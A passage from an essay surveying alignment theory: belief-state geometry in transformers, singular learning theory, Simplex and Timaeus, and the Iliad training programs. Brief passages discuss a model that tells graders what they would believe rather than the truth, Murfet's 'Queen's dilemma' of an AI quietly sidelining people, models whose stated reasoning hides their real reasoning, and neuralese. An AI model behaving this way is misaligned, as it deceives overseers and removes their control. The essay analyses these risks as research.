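*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how closely an attention head could approximate ideal belief updating on Mess3. An ideal observer updates its belief after every letter, and each update depends on the one before. An attention head cannot do this, because it adds up separate contributions from all earlier positions at once. The best it could do is start from the belief one would hold without any evidence, calculate how far each earlier letter would shift that belief on its own, shrink each shift according to the letter's distance, and add up the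 results. For the version of Mess3 used in the paper, a letter's influence should fall to 55% with each step back, so a letter five places before the latest one should have about 5% of the latest letter's influence.

The trained network closely followed this procedure. After the attention step, its activations formed a fractal that differed from the true one but matched the restricted calculation. The feed-forward layer that followed turned it into the true one. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than a regression alone, because the team derived the attention weights and the intermediate shape from the theory. The result still covers only one family of processes.

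A more direct test is to change a belief and see whether the predictions change to match. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two processes that respond to each other's output. The networks represented beliefs about the two processes in separate parts of the residual stream. When the team replaced the belief about one process with a belief taken from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. So these networks use their belief states, at least for the next prediction. The method did not work on every process the team tried.

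### From tiny processes to language

The processes in the 2024 paper had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Large language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A belief about N hidden states requires N − 1 numbers, which for realistic text would be far more than the residual stream can hold. When Filan asked how worried he should be about larger processes, Shai said he should be "excited, not scared". Large models must be compressing their beliefs, Shai said, and the theory helps researchers ask how.

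One possible answer is that networks divide the world into parts. Twenty independent hidden variables with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and a belief about all the combinations needs nearly that many numbers. Separate beliefs about each variable need only two numbers per variable, or 40 in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* with five small processes running in parallel. They merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. A joint belief about all five processes would have needed 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would have needed only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and each process had its own nearly separate part of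 the residual stream.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are noise, so the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that with 20% noise, but later expanded with more noise. They seem biased toward keeping the beliefs separate, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

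In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai found that several types of network represent some processes in far fewer dimensions than ordinary hidden states would need. These networks use more general mathematical states, like those of quantum theory, but still run on ordinary computers.

These savings make it plausible that large models track beliefs too, but all the networks were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden process, without further training, and repeated this for 40 processes. Late in the prompt, linear regression recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and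 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For two of the four families of processes, next-letter probabilities could not account for the fit. When the team replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the models' predictions generally shifted to match the new beliefs, while random beliefs had no such effect.

This is the best evidence so far that the theory applies to real language models, but the numbers overstate its strength. The team chose processes that the models could predict well. For most of the families, the regression also scored surprisingly high on sequences with no long-range structure, so part of the fit does not come from tracking the process. The interventions may have worked only by changing the next-letter prediction that each belief contains, and the team could not establish whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

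Strings of letters are also very different from ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbors on a ring. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A regression on this model's activations predicted an ideal observer's beliefs about the direction with an R² of 0.49.

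However, a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, rather than to a neighbor, still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognizing the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and only a small part from modeling how the hidden variable moves. The first model's representation of the eight directions is clearer evidence that it had learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted its activations best, which was not the case for the control models.

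### When nobody knows the process

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers built the hidden process themselves, so they could calculate the correct beliefs and look for them, which nobody can do for internet text. Shai and colleagues expected the calculation to become intractable as processes and texts grow. In an online discussion of the theory, one participant suspected that computing exact epsilon-machines for realistic data is also intractable, but did not know of a proof, and concluded that approximate methods should be a priority.

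Riechers told Filan that for neural networks the epsilon-machine matters less than how beliefs change. Researchers therefore don't need to build an epsilon-machine, but they still have to find belief states without knowing in advance what those states are about.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) was a first attempt, made with Simplex's support. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, and searched for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In a small network trained on five artificial processes, the method found all five without prior information about them, with a mean R² of 0.61. He then applied it to Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on ordinary web text.

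It produced 13 candidate groups. If a group encodes a belief, the position within the shape should predict the model's next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples. Levinson reports that none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although according to the caption of his results table, one did.

He also tried to steer the model's writing with some of the groups, but no group has yet passed all the tests. The highest-scoring group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. A random group scored nearly as high, though, and the grammatical group had passed the prediction test only near the corners of its triangle, where one feature can account for most of the prediction. It failed in the middle, where a belief should be a mixture of possibilities. Two other groups passed the prediction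 test in both places, but their meaning was too unclear for a steering test.

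## 2025 and 2026: Linking the theories to agency, and training researchers

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both require researchers to look inside networks, which is slow and much harder than testing a model's behavior. In *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025), Gietelink Oldenziel and seven co-authors argue that testing is not enough. They say alignment needs a theory of how patterns in training data become structure inside a model, and of how that structure determines what the model does in new situations.

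### From data to behavior

The argument starts from the problem that models with equal training loss can have learned different solutions, as in the earlier example of the functions x and x². Suppose one model answers questions truthfully and another gives whatever answer a human grader would believe. The two agree on every question the grader can check. They may differ on the rest, but the grader has no answer key for those questions and so can't detect the difference by testing.

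Most alignment methods shape a model's internal structure only indirectly. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good behavior, or on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and hope that the right structure forms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to industrial chemistry. AI engineers choose the ingredients and conditions and can forecast the loss, as chemists forecast a yield, but they don't know in advance what properties the model will have. The UK AI Security Institute shares this worry, and *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists ways in which a model with a good training loss could still act unsafely, e.g. when given unfamiliar inputs or hostile prompts.

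None of this depends on singular learning theory. The theory comes in with a stronger claim, that training might miss the aligned solution even when the data single it out as the best one. The paper compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a slightly lower loss. By the free energy formula, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

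where n is the number of samples, Δλ is the amount by which the complex solution's learning coefficient is higher, and ΔL is the amount by which its loss is lower.

For example, suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on one example in 10,000, and each such error adds 5 to the loss. ΔL is then 0.0005. If Δλ is 3, the right-hand side is 6,000, and the shortcut has the advantage until the learner has trained on about 67,000 examples. By then the rare case has come up about seven times. If the case never comes up, the two losses are equal and the shortcut keeps its advantage however much data is added.

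### How far the argument reaches

The main evidence that real training behaves like this is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that solve regression problems. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and then moved to one with a higher λ, as the formula predicts. But the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one had memorized its training problems, so most people would have preferred the simpler one. The formula contains only loss and complexity, so it can't show that the simpler solution is the misaligned one.

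For that, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely on a separate premise, that human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, and that a rough heuristic takes fewer effective parameters. This is plausible for a network trained from scratch. It is less plausible for a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, because the model has learned many of those distinctions in order to predict text, and acting on them may add little complexity. The paper gives no estimate of λ for an aligned or a misaligned solution, and describes the mechanism as a proof of concept.

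Vaintrob's objection also matters more here than for the theory in general. The whole argument is about what happens with limited data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the formula's errors can then be very large for big networks.

The paper answers two other objections. The first is that trial and error has worked well so far and may continue to. The paper replies that steam engines also began with tinkering, but as engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments in Britain and France investigated, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The analogy is reasonable, but steam engines also ran for a long time before the theory existed, and society could survive their accidents and learn from them. The second objection is that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. The paper concedes that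 the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach, but points out that interpretability researchers have already found a lot of meaningful structure in large models.

They propose two lines of work, which they call learning to read and learning to write. Reading means giving interpretability a mathematical foundation. Writing, or "patterning", means learning which patterns in the data produce which behavior, so that developers can choose data that produces the behavior they want. The case for reading networks is strong even without the free energy argument, because networks with equal test scores can use different algorithms. Whether singular learning theory is the right tool for writing depends on measurements that the paper does not contain.

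### Simplex and Timaeus

On October 1, 2026, Gietelink Oldenziel published *Simplex vs Timaeus: Round One*, a short comparison of the two research organizations. He said people often asked him how they differed. He wrote that both take a "fundamental science" approach to alignment and that each inherited a sophisticated mathematical framework, Timaeus from Watanabe and Simplex from Crutchfield.

The two frameworks address different questions about the same network. Timaeus starts from the idea, as The Cognitive Revolution summarizes it, that training data determine the geometry of the loss, which affects the solution training reaches. Simplex asks what any good solution must represent, given the process that produced the data. For the three-state process Mess3, computational mechanics predicts the fractal of belief states but not when in training it will form. A rise in λ could mark when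 a new structure forms, but λ is a single number and does not show what that structure represents.

The belief-state experiments leave open why ordinary training produces linear representations when Goldstein's hand-built transformer works without them. Answering this seems to require both theories. The question concerns how training selects among equally accurate solutions, which singular learning theory is meant to explain. An obvious test would be to estimate λ for the hand-built network and for a trained one of the same design. If the trained network's λ were clearly lower, singular learning theory would have explained something that computational mechanics leaves open.

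*You Are What You Eat* links the fields only loosely. It cites computational mechanics for the view that the most concise description of a process is often an algorithm, then takes its mathematics of model selection from Watanabe. It does not derive a relation between λ and belief states. Timaeus and Simplex do cooperate, and Timaeus lists Simplex as a partner for ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on theoretical alignment.

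### From prediction to goals

Even a joint theory would be mostly about prediction. Two observers can have the same belief state but want opposite things. For example, an umbrella seller and a couple planning an outdoor wedding may both believe there is a 70% chance of rain. Predicting what an agent will do from its beliefs also requires knowing how it ranks the outcomes, and the experiments on belief states did not look for such a ranking.

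Singular learning theory has a different gap, because its standard results assume that samples come from a fixed source, while an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. For example, a video service that recommends more football will collect more data about football fans and less about everyone else. In the formula above, L and λ both depend on the source of the data, so they change whenever the agent's behavior changes what it sees. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this as a further challenge for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. They suggest starting from statistics for dependent data and from known connections between reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference.

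They also suggest how goals might come from data. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any aim. If that pattern runs through the training data, a network might learn it deeply. In Murfet's similar "Queen's dilemma", an AI that has learned the pattern that people make poor decisions might sideline them without ever openly contradicting them. Neither argument explains why a network that represents a pattern would act on it, since a novelist can understand ambition well enough to write an ambitious character without being ambitious.

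Simplex's founders hope to learn more from an AI system's internal structure than from its behavior. Riechers told Astera that some AI systems give plausible explanations that do not match their real reasoning, and that without understanding their activations "we're largely blind to the system's intentions". That is a good reason to study activations, but Simplex has so far found beliefs in them, and it would need another theory to recognize an intention.

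### One agent or many

Gietelink Oldenziel's own writing on agents in 2026 makes little use of either framework. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, posted in May, replies to Seb Krier, who had written that most of AI's value would come from products rather than models, and that people overrate individual intelligence because most innovation comes from cooperation and competition. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks this mistakes a human limitation for a fact about intelligence. People need prices, contracts and property because they cannot see each other's thoughts or copy each other's skills, but AI systems could share what they learn by copying weights. He adds that the best general models already beat specialized ones at nearly every task, so it makes little economic sense to train many different AIs. He expects something like a "hivemind", whose parts would have no more reason to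 trade with each other than the two halves of a brain do.

For support, he points to AIXI and to Solomonoff induction, the idealized prediction method behind it. He takes from them the idea that many intelligences can be merged into one that is almost as good as each of them at its own task. This is a theorem for prediction. If the probabilities from 1,000 predictors are averaged with equal weights, the average gives any sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the best predictor gives it. Its total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, higher than the best predictor's, no matter how long the sequence is.

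The same is not true of goals. Tomorrow's weather will show which of two predictors deserves more weight, but no observation can resolve a conflict between two agents that want different things. If opposing companies in a lawsuit used the same model for their legal work, the shared weights would not make the two copies seek the same verdict. The post therefore makes a fairly good case that one model will do most tasks, but a weaker case that its copies will form a single agent.

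One reader objected that a model becomes useful at a job only when it has the context for that job, so limited resources would still lead to many specialized AIs. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this context is usually small, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years and much of what they learn in that time is common to the profession. He added that AIs can exchange the rest far faster than people can. The reader replied that one model might well be able to learn any job, but new context would keep growing at least as fast as a model's capacity to absorb it. Another reader thought AIs that update their own weights might diverge until they could no longer swap skills easily. Others said that an AI importing weights from elsewhere has to check that they serve its own interests, and that an AI that has learned to cheat may cheat other AIs too.

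In August, *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have* returned to some of these points. Gietelink Oldenziel put continual learning first. A model with this feature updates its own weights while in use. He thinks its absence is plausibly the main reason AIs still feel like tools rather than agents and have not directly replaced most office workers. The other features were reasoning in activation vectors instead of English (often called "neuralese"), direct exchange of such vectors between AIs, and copies of Claude so closely connected that they amount to one "ClaudeGlobal". He was more cautious about the last feature than in May, and answered "Maybe" to the idea of millions of separate AIs that trade and compete.

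The first commenter objected to the post's title, arguing that AI companies could agree to ban neuralese and that saying future AIs "will have" it presents a choice as inevitable. Another was pessimistic, and noted that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI safety advocate, had co-signed a paper on the value of readable reasoning and, a year later, a paper on a different kind of reasoning model. A third said that a senior academic's name on a paper is weak evidence of that person's views. The first objection is fair, since the post gives reasons why neuralese might be efficient but no reason why companies could not agree to avoid it.

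Continual learning bears more directly on the two theories. Gietelink Oldenziel notes that it would erase the line between training and deployment, which much of AI safety takes for granted. *era of continual learning*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, develops the same point. Almost all current alignment techniques aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. If the weights kept changing, regular inspections would make more sense than one check before release, and users might be able to plant harmful behavior in a model that learns from them. A theory of how structure forms during training would then apply to AI systems throughout their use. But developers would lose the natural stopping point at which developmental interpretability might let them intervene, and the data would depend on the model's own actions, which the theory does not yet cover.

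### Iliad

Much of Gietelink Oldenziel's practical work since 2024 has gone into Iliad. He had complained early on that agent foundations was hard for outsiders to enter, and Iliad has built several of the institutions the field lacked. It began with a conference, ILIAD, announced in June 2024. In AXRP's *38.2* (2024), Hoogland described the conference as covering singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agent foundations, the three fields Gietelink Oldenziel had promoted.

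The *Proceedings of ILIAD* followed in April 2025, and the second conference, ODYSSEY, ran for five days in Berkeley that August. A third, AENEID, was planned for August 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel's forum page also includes announcements of agent foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026, and of a forthcoming Alignment Journal in March 2026. The field's main results are often published as forum posts, so a journal could matter because it would give university researchers publications that their departments recognize.

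Iliad's teaching programs grew out of a research residency it piloted with PIBBSS, another organization that brings scientists into alignment. Iliad's *Announcing*, from February 2026, describes two programs in London. The Intensive is a month-long course that covers learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations, the theory of reinforcement learning and methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Fellowship participants spend three months on a research project with a mentor. Iliad looks for strong mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists, but does not require a doctorate. When a reader asked whether a physics degree with some proof-based mathematics was enough, the answer was yes, and "Claude can fill in the rest". Iliad made the course materials public in May.

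Timaeus had similar aims from the start. In its 2023 announcement, it planned to bring scientists into alignment through concrete projects and to pilot a university course in Melbourne. It also took on trainees through MATS. According to MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, scholars in that stream met Murfet weekly as a group and Hoogland more often, one-on-one. The stream favored applicants who could write software and run experiments with little help, and did not expect them to know singular learning theory already. Iliad selects more for mathematical ability, which suits work that may take longer to produce useful results.

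### Theory on short timelines

How far off that benefit can be depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and Gietelink Oldenziel's view on this has changed a lot. In an earlier comment, he reported a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*. Gietelink Oldenziel paid $1,000 at once, and Kokotajlo will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no artificial general intelligence in 2030. Ramana Kumar will judge whether there is convincing evidence that such a system is operating. Even ignoring what the money could have earned elsewhere, Gietelink Oldenziel would profit on average only if the chance of no such system by then was above about 91%.

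On September 18, 2026 he published *Superintelligence this Christmas*. He thought it plausible that AI had begun, or was about to begin, to improve itself in a strong sense, and that the world might be on track for superintelligence by Christmas if companies kept racing. He noted that this was much faster than any forecast, including *AI 2027*, which many people had considered outrageously fast. Even as a possibility, this is very far from the view that the bet implies.

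That forecast is awkward for someone who promotes mathematical theory. *Research Agenda*, a post about a different approach to alignment, warns that researchers who start from something too abstract will not reach a practical method in time, and gives some agent foundations work as an example. It also warns that if researchers start from something too concrete, their results will not carry over to superintelligence. The first warning applies less to singular learning theory and computational mechanics than to most of agent foundations, because researchers can already test both theories on existing language models. But neither has yet produced a method that a developer could use to determine whether a new model is safe to release.

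Iliad concluded that it should train people faster. In August 2026 it announced three additional Fellowship cohorts, all to start before the end of the year, reasoning that timelines were short and that the sooner people joined the field, the better. If the Christmas forecast is right, this would hardly help, because a three-month fellowship that starts in September ends in December, leaving its graduates a few weeks to do anything useful.

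The programs make more sense if superintelligence takes several more years, or if the race slows down. New researchers could then finish projects, and some could become mentors. They may also be useful if AI systems take over much of alignment research, because someone will have to judge whether a proposed definition of a goal, or a proof about it, applies to the actual system. But that is difficult even for experts, and a month's course is a short preparation for it.
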